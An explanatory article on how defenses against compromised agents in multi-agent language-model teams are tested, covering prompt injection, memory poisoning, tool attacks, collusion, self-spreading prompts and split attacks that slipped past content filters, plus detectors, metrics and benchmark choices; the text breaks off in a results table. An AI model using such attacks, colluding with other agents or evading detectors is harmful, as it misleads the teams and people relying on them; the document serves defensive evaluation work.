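# How Defenses Against Compromised Agents in Language-Model Teams Are Evaluated

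## Compromised agents and the defenses against them

A multi-agent system is a team of language-model agents that exchange messages over one or more rounds to produce a joint answer or action. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each agent by four parts: a backbone model (the language model it runs on), a role set by written instructions, a memory of earlier exchanges and outside documents, and tools such as a web search engine. Developers use these teams for tasks such as writing software or answering difficult questions, with several agents working on the same problem and criticizing one another's reasoning.

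Exchanging messages lets agents correct each other's mistakes, but it also lets an attacker who controls one agent reach the others. A compromised agent is a team member whose instructions, memory or tools an attacker fully or partly controls. The other members are honest agents, though they can still make mistakes or be misled by what a compromised agent writes. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many defenses that try to identify compromised agents and isolate them from the rest of the team, some with detection scores near 100%. How informative these scores are depends on how the researchers tested the defenses.

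### Eight agents and one question

Suppose eight agents discuss a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. An attacker controls agents 6, 7 and 8 and wants the team to answer C. The agents follow ordinary multi-agent debate, as in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025). Each agent first answers alone and gives its reasons, then in every round reads the others' latest responses and answers again. The majority of the final answers becomes the team's answer. In this example, the debate lasts three rounds and each agent reads the responses of all the others. These numbers are typical of published tests. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on teams of eight, and Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, compromised exactly three agents and measured the damage after three rounds.

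| | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agents 6 to 8 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | B | B | B | D | C | B 4, C 3, D 1 |
| Round 1 | B | B | B | C | C | B 4, C 4 |
| Round 2 | B | B | C | C | C | B 3, C 5 |
| Round 3 | B | C | C | C | C | B 2, C 6 |

Agent 5 starts with a poor answer, D, and switches to C after reading three messages that argue for it. Agent 4 now sees that C has as many supporters as B, and switches to C in the next round. Agent 3 follows. The attacker never controls a majority of the agents, and three of the six votes for C come from honest agents. A vote on the first answers, without discussion, would have produced B.

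Experiments do show this kind of group pressure. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time, while agents facing an incorrect majority corrected themselves less often. The pressure seems to work through persistence more than eloquence. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies debates in which some agents hold false information. Such an agent drew 0.17 to 0.53 switches toward its answer per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for an ordinary peer, because it disagreed more often and because of where in the debate it spoke. In any single disagreement, it was no more persuasive than another dissenter.

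The size of the effect varies widely between studies. In one setting, Wang and colleagues saw the share of agents with malicious or incorrect behavior rise from 29% to 46% over three rounds. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less conversion. With three of five agents colluding, the final answer went from right to wrong on 28.30% of the tasks the team had solved without an attack, yet only 3.26% of the honest agents that started out correct changed their answer. This gap suggests the colluding agents did most of their damage through their own weight in the final decision. The eight-agent example, where three of five honest agents end up on the wrong side, is a bad case and probably not typical.

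Honest teams also reach wrong answers through discussion. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three honest agents consistently raised the share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer. A wrong consensus after discussion is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a tester needs to run the same team on the same question without an attacker for comparison.

### How an agent becomes compromised

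Researchers group attacks into families by how they reach the agent. Prompt injection inserts instructions into text the agent reads or into the agent's own instructions. Memory poisoning inserts false records into what the agent remembers or looks up. Tool attacks work through a tool's description or output. The families differ in how much of the agent's messages the attacker controls, which matters for detection because detectors usually examine only those messages.

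An attacker who can write an agent's responses has the most control. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) assumes an attacker with this ability, who tests and refines candidate responses on a stand-in team before using them on the real one. Replacing an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that define its role, gives the attacker slightly less control. The attacker sets the goal for every round, but the backbone model still chooses the words. Liu and colleagues replace system prompts to make several agents push the same wrong answer, pick wrong answers independently, or send different claims to different readers.

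An attacker who poisons an agent's memory supplies false premises, and the agent draws the conclusion itself, in its usual style. If the false text is in a searchable document store, it has an effect only when it ranks among the few documents the agent's query retrieves. An instruction hidden in a tool's output does nothing until the agent calls the tool, and even then the model may ignore it. A nominally compromised agent can therefore send only ordinary messages in a given run, and the tester has to decide how to label it.

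Some attacks go beyond compromising a few members. Liu and colleagues also inject text into the task, which reaches every agent and leaves no unaffected agents for comparison. They also compromise the orchestrator, which hands out tasks and produces the final answer, so it can discard the agents' conclusions and return something else. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, separates attackers by whether they control outside content, a user account, one or more members, or shared infrastructure such as the message router. Most of the defenses discussed below address compromised members, so a good result for them implies little about a compromised router.

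### The detect-and-prune sequence

The most common design looks for the agent that differs from the rest. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) gives a short general description, and the details below come from Wang and colleagues and from Miao and colleagues. After the agents write their messages for a round, the defense does the following.

1. **Embed the messages.** A text encoder such as Sentence-BERT turns agent $i$'s message into an embedding $h_i$, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for similar texts. In the example, the four messages for B would probably lie near one another, the three for C somewhere else, and agent 5's argument for D on its own. Nothing in this step checks which answer is correct.

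2. **Combine them along the communication graph.** The graph is the map of which agent reads which agent's messages; common shapes are a chain, a tree and a star. A graph neural network, a model that updates each point in a graph from the points linked to it, adds this context to each embedding. Miao and colleagues use a simple version: they join the agent's own embedding, an average over its neighbors and an average over the whole team, and pass the result through a small network to get a representation $z_i$. A message can look unremarkable alone and strange beside what the agent's neighbors wrote.

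3. **Score each agent.** The detector turns $z_i$ into a suspicion score. Wang and colleagues use a supervised detector, one trained on examples labeled as compromised or honest, whose output is a probability of compromise. Miao and colleagues use an unsupervised detector, trained on attack-free runs only, which scores an agent by how little it resembles the team on average: $s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity.

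4. **Prune.** The defense flags every agent above a threshold, or fills a flag budget, a fixed number of agents that it must flag in every run. It then cuts the flagged agents' outgoing links, so that the others no longer read them.

5. **Continue.** The next round runs on the reduced graph, and the defense repeats the check when it ends.

Suppose the detector runs right after the first answers and gives agents 1 to 4 scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Agent 5, the only one to answer D, gets 0.60. Of the compromised agents, 6 and 7 get 0.90 and 0.80, while agent 8 gets 0.40 because it writes more cautiously. Either a threshold of 0.5 or a flag budget of three would remove the outgoing links of agents 5, 6 and 7. Agents 1 to 4 now read one another and a single argument for C. Agent 5 still reads the others, sees four answers of B, and plausibly adopts it. B then wins by five votes to three,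 or by four to one if pruned agents also lose their votes. A test ought to state whether they do.

The defense kept the team's answer correct, but it missed one attacker and pruned one honest agent, agent 5. If agent 5 had been the only member with the right answer, the same pruning would have removed that answer from the discussion.

The detector's timing also matters. If it first runs after round 2, agents 4 and 5 already argue for C, and cutting off agents 6 to 8 does not change their position. More generally, Yang and colleagues distinguish containing an attack from recovering from it, since false content can remain in memories and in other agents' conclusions after its source is gone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which can act only after some agents have been compromised.

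### Other kinds of defense

**A reviewing model.** A defense can have a language model read the messages instead of comparing their embeddings. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an oversight agent that follows messages and tool calls as they happen, and can raise an alert, rewrite a message or negotiate with the agent in question. This reviewer has privileged access to the whole system, and the paper assumes that the attacker cannot compromise it. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes a narrower defense for medical teams, which separates the patient's findings from the agents' clinical judgments and checks each judgment against the findings alone. Such reviewers can in principle notice that an argument is wrong, which an embedding cannot show directly.

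**Signals from inside the model.** A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. When the probabilities are spread over many candidates, the model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues average the uncertainty at the most uncertain steps in a message and convert the result into a confidence score. They then either withhold low-confidence messages or attach the score and instruct the agents reading them to discount them. The method needs access to token probabilities, which an outside service may not provide. It also assumes that models write misleading text with less confidence than honest text.

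**Fixed rules outside the model.** *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) lets the system's owner specify which agents may contact which others, in what message formats and with what capabilities, and ordinary program code enforces these rules. Such a rule can stop a database agent from sending material straight to an email service, however persuasive the injected instruction is. It would not help in the eight-agent example, where every agent may send answers to every other and a wrong answer has the same format as a right one. *MAS-Guard* therefore also uses a language model to check message content.

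Another defense is to change how the team combines answers, as with the secure aggregation rule in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. Plain voting competes well with more elaborate schemes. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, when only one agent held false information, debate did no better than a majority vote among agents with the same exposure. A tester might reasonably include a vote without discussion as a baseline.

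### The basic metrics

AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. It describes how the detector ranks agents, so it needs no threshold. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%. The example has three compromised and five honest agents, which gives 15 pairs of one compromised and one honest agent. Agents 6 and 7 score higher than all five honest agents, and agent 8 scores higher than all but agent 5, so 14 of the 15 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is about 93%.

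The false positive rate is the share of honest agents, or honest messages, that the detector flags. The rate above was one in five, or 20%. A flag budget of three forces some false positives even when no agent on the team is compromised.

For the other two metrics, suppose the team answers 100 questions with no defense in place, once without an attack and once with one. It gets 80 right without the attack, so its clean accuracy is 80%. If it gets 77 right on the same questions with the defense on and no attack, the defense lowers clean accuracy by three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy alongside accuracy under attack to show such losses.

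Attack success rate is the share of cases the attacker wins, but papers define a case differently. Suppose that under attack the team correctly answers 50 of 100 questions, including 48 of the 80 it answered correctly without the attack and two it had missed. Liu and colleagues count only the questions the team answered correctly without the attack, which gives 32 out of 80, or 40%. Counting every wrong answer under attack gives 50%. Wang and colleagues count agents instead of questions. In the table's single undefended run, six of eight agents finish on C, so the rate is 75%, or 60% if only honest agents are counted.

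### What a test has to establish

The meaning of a detector's 93% AUC on this team depends first on what the three compromised agents were doing. Loudly repeating C under a hostile system prompt is a different attack from quoting a planted document, and the detector may handle only one of them. The result also depends on what information the detector had in advance. It may have trained on labeled examples of the same attack used in the test, or been told exactly how many agents were compromised and allowed to flag that many. Even if the detector ranks agents well, that does not guarantee a correct final vote. The AUC also doesn't show how much accuracy the team loses, or how many extra model calls and how much delay the defense adds, when there is no attack.

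Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knew about the defense. A static attack stays the same whatever defense the team uses, while an attacker designs or optimizes an adaptive attack against the defense under test. In the example, an attacker who knew that the defense could flag only three agents would have good reason to keep agent 5 arguing for D, because each time the defense flags agent 5, one compromised agent remains free to talk.

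## Choosing the test system and the attacks

To test a defense, a researcher has to choose a task, a communication graph and a backbone model for the team, and decide how the compromised agents behave. Later papers have copied many of these choices from an early study by Wang and colleagues, which introduced the defense G-Safeguard in February 2025.

### The G-Safeguard experiments

Wang and colleagues attacked their teams through prompts, tools and memory. In the prompt-injection tests, the teams debated questions from CSQA (multiple choice, everyday common sense), MMLU (multiple choice, academic subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). The tool attacks came from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The memory attacks followed PoisonRAG, a study of false data planted in recommender systems.

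To produce training data, the researchers combined questions with graphs of five densities. A density of 0.2 means that a fifth of the possible links between agents exist, and at 1.0 every agent reads every other. They sampled 800 of these combinations for the prompt-injection data, ran the discussions on GPT-4o-mini and trained the detector on the recorded messages. They tested it on chain, tree, star and random graphs and with five 2024 backbone models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

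A further experiment applied a detector trained on teams of eight to teams of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 agents. Attacks spread less with the detector on, but agents in these larger teams no longer debated and only exchanged messages along the links, so team size and activity changed together. In another experiment, agents took on different roles in CAMEL, a role-playing framework, but still answered CSQA and MMLU questions.

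Each setting has one fixed instruction for honest agents and another for compromised ones. In general terms, they are as follows.

| Setting | Honest agents | Compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA and MMLU | Solve the question with the others | Treat a supplied answer as correct, conceal its source and argue the others into it |
| GSM8K | Solve the problem with the others | Contradict the others' answers, right or wrong |
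| InjecAgent | Help the user with the available tools | Find the instruction hidden in a tool's output and pass it on |
| PoisonRAG | Answer, then settle the answer in discussion | Answer from supplied documents, then convince the others |

In the memory setting, compromised agents get false documents and an instruction to convince people, while honest agents get neither. A real victim of memory poisoning would keep its ordinary instructions. A detector could therefore score well by picking up the more insistent tone, even if it is poor at spotting poisoned memory. Giving both groups the same instructions and changing only the documents would show whether the detector can spot the poisoning itself.

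In the tool setting, Wang and colleagues kept only InjecAgent cases in which the attack had failed against GPT-4o-mini. This filter is sensible for GPT-4o-mini, because if an agent resists the hidden instruction on its own, any later misbehavior must have come from the discussion. The filter doesn't work for every backbone model. In the chain graph, about 3% of GPT-4o-mini agents misbehaved before the discussion started, compared with 50% of Llama agents. Much of the Llama agents' misbehavior therefore didn't come from other agents' messages, and cutting links between agents could not have prevented it.

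### How the setup became a convention

Miao and colleagues reused the three attack families, the five data sources, the four graph types and the prompt structure. They also cite G-Safeguard for their choice of exactly three compromised agents per team. Their main addition to the attacks was a second memory attack, which used CSQA questions. In January 2026, *INFA-Guard* (2026), a defense that also tracks honest agents misled by the attack, used the same three families and five data sources and also credited Wang and colleagues.

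Reusing a test lets researchers compare a new defense with earlier ones. If the new defense is tested against new attacks, researchers can't tell whether a better score reflects a better defense or easier attacks. With a shared setup, Miao and colleagues could compare G-Safeguard and their own method on the same cases.

But later papers also reuse the weak parts, such as the math attack. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, prompt injection on CSQA caused 33% to 50% of agents in undefended teams to misbehave, depending on the graph. On GSM8K the range was only 10% to 14%. *INFA-Guard* reports a similar gap in one of its configurations, with 59.3% on CSQA and 18.0% on GSM8K. This is plausibly because an agent can redo a short calculation, and a colleague who merely contradicts it gives it no reason to change the result. A low attack success rate on GSM8K is weak evidence for a defense,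 since the attack has little effect even without one.

### When three families amount to one test

Different ways of compromising an agent can produce the same messages. In the eight-agent example, agent 6 argues for C. The attacker may have replaced its system prompt or planted a document in its memory that says C is correct. If agent 6 writes much the same paragraph either way, the paragraph's embedding will also be much the same, and the second attack will add almost nothing to the test.

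Two of G-Safeguard's three attack families come close to this. Prompt injection (on CSQA and MMLU) and memory poisoning both end with an agent openly arguing for a wrong answer. The tool attack instead produces a relayed instruction, which is probably also easy to spot because honest agents in that setting have little reason to pass on such instructions.

Miao and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the attack families overlap. They applied BlindGuard's similarity score directly to the Sentence-BERT embeddings, without the trained network. On CSQA, the score's AUC was 66% to 78% for prompt injection and 71% to 75% for memory poisoning, depending on the graph. Measuring how much an agent differs from the group therefore detects both attacks about equally well.

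On the other hand, G-Safeguard trained on prompt injection had an AUC of only about 60% when tested on the CSQA memory attack. I think these results together mean that both kinds of message look unusual, but in different ways, and that a supervised detector can learn to recognize one without learning to recognize the other.

The number of attack families is therefore a poor measure of how varied an attack set is. Testers can measure variety better by comparing the messages directly, for instance by training a detector on one attack and testing it on another. Both attacks should use the same questions, as in the CSQA comparison. Otherwise the detector may fail because the subject changed rather than because the attacks differ.

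### Attacks outside the usual set

Researchers have documented many attacks that this set leaves out, and several of them break an assumption behind the detect-and-prune design.

**Altered messages.** *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) studies an attacker who changes messages on their way between agents but leaves the agents themselves alone, so there is no compromised agent to find. If the attacker changes only what agent 2 sends to agent 3, the other recipients still get the original. A detector that reads agent 2's own record finds nothing wrong, while one that reads the delivered copy may flag agent 2. Pruning agent 2 would stop the false message but also remove an honest agent. For this attack, the tester should label links, rather than agents, as compromised or clean.

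A self-spreading prompt is malicious content that makes the agents that read it pass it on. Yang and colleagues describe cases where such content spreads through messages, retrieved documents and stored memories. An agent that was honest in round 1 can be a source of the attack by round 3, so a label assigned at the start can become wrong. The tester has to decide in advance whether flagging such an agent counts as a success or a false positive. A flag budget of three is also too small once five agents are spreading the content.

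**Blocking attacks.** The attacker may want to stop the team from getting anything done. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that spread between agents, discusses one such attack, CORBA, which disrupts cooperation and keeps consuming computing resources. The compromised agent doesn't have to argue for a wrong answer. If the tester measures accuracy only on completed runs, the results leave out the most successful attacks, so unfinished runs need to count as failures.

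**Collusion.** Three agents with the same instruction already work toward the same outcome, but colluding agents can also coordinate. Yang and colleagues describe compromised agents that do this through ordinary-looking messages, so that their agreement passes for independent evidence. They also cite work in which every report is true but the group still reaches a false conclusion, so checking each message for errors would find nothing. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tool-using teams, adds a case where agents with similar jobs deliberately contradict each other and the task may never get finished.

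**Attacks split across agents.** *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies attacks that place one part in the user's request and another in a compromised agent. Each part looks harmless, and the harm appears only when the system combines them. Llama Guard and PromptGuard, two filters that classify text as unsafe or manipulative, did not reliably stop these attacks, and neither did restrictions on tools. *Agents Under Siege* (Shahroz, Tan and colleagues, 2025) spreads an attack over a network with limited bandwidth and delayed messages. This attack was up to seven times as effective as conventional ones, and variants of the same two filters failed against it. These failures are a reason to test a defense against split attacks before claiming that it protects broadly. Both filters judge a text by its content, so the results don't show how well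 a detector that combines neighboring agents' messages would do.

**Harmful actions and leaks.** In a team with real tools, an attack can do damage outside the conversation. Yang and colleagues trace an attack in which external content passes through honest agents to one that can run code or send email, and every handoff may look like normal work. A detector that checks messages at the end of a round can't stop an email sent during that round. A leak can also leave the final answer correct, so task accuracy would not reveal the attack.

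### Choosing a task

Multiple-choice debate is a good choice for early experiments because each question has a known answer, a run takes little compute, and the tester can repeat it with one detail changed. It is much less clear whether the results predict anything about teams that write code or use tools.

One difference is that debaters all do the same job, so their messages are similar most of the time and it makes sense to treat an unusual one as suspicious. In a software team, a planner, a programmer and a tester produce different kinds of text by design, and some of it is code. A score based on similarity to the rest of the team could flag the only tester every time. The CAMEL experiment only partly addresses this concern. G-Safeguard identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy when agents had different roles, but all the agents were working on the same multiple-choice question.

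An and colleagues provide broader evidence. They connected six existing multi-agent systems, including the software-development team MetaGPT and a debate system, to a common test environment. Their 1,356 test cases cover math, programming, science and medicine. The attacks enter through outside inputs, agents' role descriptions or messages between agents, and are meant to redirect the team, disrupt its work or extract secrets. The researchers found that defenses developed in simplified settings often didn't work in these systems, and that some made attacks worse. This is a reason to doubt any defense tested only on debate, though it doesn't establish that a particular one will fail.

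An and colleagues also point out that an easy task can hide the effect of an attack. If one working agent can solve the problem alone, the team may succeed whatever the compromised member does. They had a language model rate candidate tasks from 1 to 5 on complexity, on how well the work divides into parts, and on ambiguity, and kept complex, divisible tasks with little ambiguity. Many CSQA questions would probably score low on divisibility.

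Kavathekar and colleagues move further from debate by building a team of four specialist agents for each of five fields: news, education, finance, healthcare and law. The legal team has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. Every task needs at least two or three of a team's agents. In the prompt-injection cases, the attack succeeds if an agent calls the malicious tool. The tools are simulated, which keeps the test safe and repeatable. The benchmark has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks. Each attack type has only 50 cases, so one case changes that type's success rate by two percentage points.

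For any task, the tester should also run the attack against a single agent. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations where this comparison could help show whether the team made the attack worse, but only six of them included it. If a single agent fails just as often, the problem may lie in the agent itself, in which case a defense that only cuts links between agents would not fix it.

### Choosing a communication graph

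Testing a defense on more than one communication graph is useful because the same detection error has different consequences in each. In a chain, false content has to pass through one agent after another. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with every other agent, so one bad message can reach the whole team in two steps. A tree falls between the two, and a random graph may have several routes around a pruned agent.

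Miao and colleagues give an example from a star network, where the outer agents communicate only through a central one. The agents were asked where an aristocratic fox hunter might live, and one of the outer agents was compromised. The detector flagged the honest central agent instead. Cutting that agent's outgoing links still stopped the attack, because the false content could no longer reach the others. A tester who reports only whether the attack spread would count this run as a success for the defense and miss the detector's error.

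The position of the compromised agent matters for a similar reason. An agent next to the final answer can do harm directly, while a distant one needs others to pass its content on. An and colleagues measure the second kind of vulnerability with

$$\mathrm{PVI} = \sum_i \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}\,\mathrm{ASR}_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the shortest distance from compromised agent $i$ to the final response and $\mathrm{ASR}_i$ is the attack success rate from that position. Suppose attacks succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time from positions one, two and three steps away. The plain average is 60%, but the index is $(1 \times 90 + 2 \times 60 + 3 \times 30)/6 = 50\%$, because it gives distant positions more weight. A high value means that attacks travel well.

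An attack's success depends on the agents' roles as well as the graph. An and colleagues ran CORBA on different combinations of the two and found that, on the same graph, the attack ranged from almost always successful to largely ineffective depending on the roles. In *The Model Knows Better*, injections succeeded in 53.7% of cases against one medical team design and 44.9% against another, with the same 100 questions and backbone model. A test that varies the graph but keeps the agents identical therefore covers only part of the variation a real system would show.

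The number of compromised agents also needs a reason. Classical results on agreement among unreliable computers require fewer than a third of them to be faulty. A team of eight can therefore have at most two, so the three attackers in the running example exceed the bound. An and colleagues use a single compromised agent partly for this reason. The classical guarantee doesn't apply directly to language models that persuade one another, but testing one and two attackers as well as three is still informative, because a detector may find a lone dissenter easily and struggle with a bloc, or the other way around.

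### Choosing a backbone model

The backbone model affects how easily honest agents give in. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CSQA with a star graph, undefended teams started with similar shares of misbehaving agents, 29% on GPT-4o and 25% on DeepSeek-V3. After three rounds, the shares had risen to 41% on GPT-4o and 74% on DeepSeek-V3. A model's accuracy when it answers alone evidently does not reliably predict how it behaves under pressure from others.

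Changing the backbone model can change how much damage an attack does without much effect on detection. Miao and colleagues repeated their CSQA prompt-injection test on Qwen3-8B, a small model. Without a defense, 75% of agents in the random graph misbehaved, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini, but they report a similar AUC for their detector. Judged only by attack success rate, the same detector would have looked much worse on Qwen3-8B.

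How well each kind of attack works also depends on the model. In *The Model Knows Better*, the teams running on Llama almost always obeyed injected instructions. A defense could look effective on those teams by catching instructions, yet do little against injected text that only states a false fact.

It is hard to say how far results on GPT-4o-mini apply to the models of 2026. BlindGuard and INFA-Guard add Qwen3 models from 2025, which extends the evidence by about a year. Newer models could shift the results in either direction. Honest agents may resist bad arguments better, or a model may refuse to play the compromised agent, so that the attack fails before the defense does anything. But a more capable attacker may write messages that are harder to tell from honest ones.

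*ChannelGuard* (2026), a defense that checks text moving between agents, tools and memory, records for each run whether the attack was stopped by the application's own check or by the model or its cloud provider. It then compares the results across several agent models. Without this record, evaluators can credit a defense with a refusal that would disappear when the owner switches to another model. A reasonable compromise is to keep GPT-4o-mini for comparison with older papers and repeat the main tests, with and without the defense, on the model the team will use.

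### Building the attack set

An evaluator can start by writing down what the attacker controls and wants. For example, a software team might have a planner, a programmer that reads web pages, a reviewer, and a tester that runs code. If the realistic attacker controls a web page and wants to run code on the tester's machine, an agent whose system prompt was replaced to make it argue for wrong answers is a poor main test, though it can stay in the set as an easy case.

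The tester should next run each candidate attack on the undefended team and on a single agent, using the intended backbone. An attack that rarely works should not count as evidence that a defense prevents harm. The tester can then read the messages from the successful runs and group the attacks by the evidence available to a detector. For the software team, a varied set might look like this.

| Evidence in the messages | Possible effect on the team | What counts as a successful attack |
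|---|---|---|
| One agent openly pushes a false claim | The reviewer insists that working code is broken | The team discards correct code |
| Each statement is true, but together they mislead | Two agents report only the favorable test results | The team accepts faulty code |
| The same harmful content appears in more agents each round | Honest agents repeat an instruction from a web page | An agent that never read the page acts on it |
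| The delivered message differs from the one sent | The tester receives a changed request | The tester carries out the changed request |
| Each message looks harmless alone | Separate pieces combine into a harmful program | The tester runs the program |
| Many messages, little progress | The planner and reviewer keep reopening settled points | The team misses its time or cost limit |

The web-page attacker cannot carry out all six attacks in the table. Altering a delivered message, for example, requires access to the channel between agents. The attacks this attacker cannot carry out belong in the test only if the defense is claimed to cover attackers who can. The results should include a separate score for each attack, because high scores on four easy attacks could make the average look good even if the defense failed completely on the other two.

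## What the detector knows before the test

The detector in the eight-agent example ranked 14 of 15 pairs correctly. That would be impressive if the detector had never encountered an attack, but much less so if it had trained on debates with the same hostile instruction. Published tests differ widely in the detector's prior exposure to attacks, even when they report the same metric on the same questions.

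| Prior knowledge | In the eight-agent example | When a real defender has it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled attacks | Recorded debates that mark agents 6 to 8 as compromised | The defender has seen the attack or can simulate it |
| The attack's wording | Training and test runs share one instruction to argue for a wrong answer | The attacker reuses a known prompt |
| Attack-free runs | Recorded debates among eight honest agents | The defender has logs and good reason to think they are clean |
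| The number of compromised agents | The detector always flags exactly three | Almost never |
| A setting tuned on the test attacks | The tester picks the threshold that works best against agents 6 to 8 | Never for a new attack |

A detector that uses such knowledge isn't necessarily badly designed, but its score applies only to a defender who has the same knowledge.

### Training on labeled agents

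G-Safeguard is a supervised detector. Labels cost nothing in an experiment, because the researchers choose which agents to compromise. Wang and colleagues train the detector by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ is compromised and 0 if it is honest, $p_i$ is the detector's estimated probability of compromise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over agents and rounds. The loss is small when the detector is confident and right. In the example, agent 6 is compromised and has a score of 0.90, which gives a loss of $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$. Agent 8 is compromised but has a score of only 0.40, and agent 5 is honest but has a score of 0.60. Each gives a loss of about 0.92, so these two agents would push the detector hardest to change.

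Any feature that separates the two groups will lower this loss, even if it has little to do with being compromised. Because Wang and colleagues use one fixed attacker prompt per setting, a high score shows only that the detector recognizes agents following that prompt. A differently worded instruction with the same aim would be a harder test.

It is unclear how much harder it is to detect attacks that were not in a detector's training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, re-tested 15 detectors that screen text for a single agent. The results suggest that the form of the training text matters more than the exact wording of the attack. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu put the instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others.

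PIGuard did far better when the training and test texts had the same form. It had trained on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code answers. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents. G-Safeguard's main tests resemble the BIPIA case because the training and test messages come from the same kind of debate and the same attacker instruction.

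### Training without attacks

Miao and colleagues argue that labeled examples of real attacks are scarce because attackers hide their work and keep changing their methods. They train BlindGuard only on attack-free runs. Training still requires something to contrast with honest behavior, so they create stand-in attacks by distorting honest agents' embeddings.

1. **Embed the honest messages.** Sentence-BERT turns agent $i$'s message into an embedding $x_i$. The encoder itself stays fixed throughout.

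2. **Distort some of the embeddings.** For a random subset of agents, the researchers replace $x_i$ with

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i\rVert},$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, which supplies a direction, and $\alpha$ is the noise strength. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the value used in the experiments, the added noise is 80% as long as the embedding itself.

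3. **Encode each agent at three levels.** A small network combines each embedding with the neighbor and team averages to form $z_i$. Because the distortion comes first, a distorted agent also shifts its neighbors' averages, much as a real attacker would change the context around it. On PoisonRAG, detection got worse when the researchers removed the neighbor and team averages.

4. **Pull like agents together and push unlike agents apart.** This is contrastive training. For two agents $i$ and $j$ with the same label (both honest or both distorted), the loss is

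$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of $z_i$ and $z_j$, $k$ runs over the agents with the opposite label, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when $i$ and $j$ become more similar to each other or less similar to the other group.

5. **Score by average dissimilarity.** In a real run there is no artificial noise. The agent least similar to the team on average gets the highest suspicion score.

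The stand-in attacks are very different from anything an attacker would write. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given embedding, so at $\alpha = 0.8$ the distorted embedding has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{1+0.8^2} \approx 0.78$ with the original. The method trains the network to detect a shift of roughly that size in any direction. The formula draws the direction uniformly at random, regardless of what the message means, although Miao and colleagues describe these examples as "semantics-aware" and deny that the method relies mainly on noise that is equal in all directions. If the method works, it is probably because real attacks also shift the embedding noticeably, and the exact direction matters less.

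### Results on known and new attacks

The main comparison by Miao and colleagues uses GPT-4o-mini as the backbone model. G-Safeguard trained on the attack type used in the test, while BlindGuard trained without attacks. The ranges below cover the chain, tree, star and random graphs.

| Attack and questions | G-Safeguard AUC | BlindGuard AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 98–100% | 76–83% |
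| Prompt injection, MMLU | 98–100% | 80–85% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 98–99% | 60–76% |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 98–100% | 80–94% |
| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | 98–100% | 76–85% |
| Memory poisoning, CSQA | 91–95% | 75–77% |

With matching labels, G-Safeguard's AUC is between 94% and 100% in nearly every setting, and BlindGuard's is usually 15 to 25 points lower. The difference in how many agents misbehave is smaller. For prompt injection on CSQA in a chain, the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds was 42% without a defense, 24% with BlindGuard and 19% with G-Safeguard.

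Miao and colleagues also tested general-purpose methods for finding unusual points in a graph. One of them, DOMINANT, had an AUC of 26% to 30% on the CSQA memory attack, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its scores evidently reflected a real difference between honest and compromised agents, but they ranked the honest ones as more unusual. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 70% to 74%, but a tester would need labeled attacks to know to reverse it. An unsupervised detector needs an assumption about which differences are suspicious, and that assumption can be wrong.

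Miao and colleagues call G-Safeguard an upper bound because it has labels, but this holds only when the labels match the attack. The paper's experiments on the CSQA memory attack let us compare four detectors with different prior knowledge.

| Detector | What it trained on | AUC across the four graphs |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labeled memory attacks | 91–95% |
| G-Safeguard | Labeled prompt injections | 60–64% |
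| BlindGuard | Attack-free runs | 73–79% |
| Similarity score on untrained embeddings | Nothing | 71–75% |

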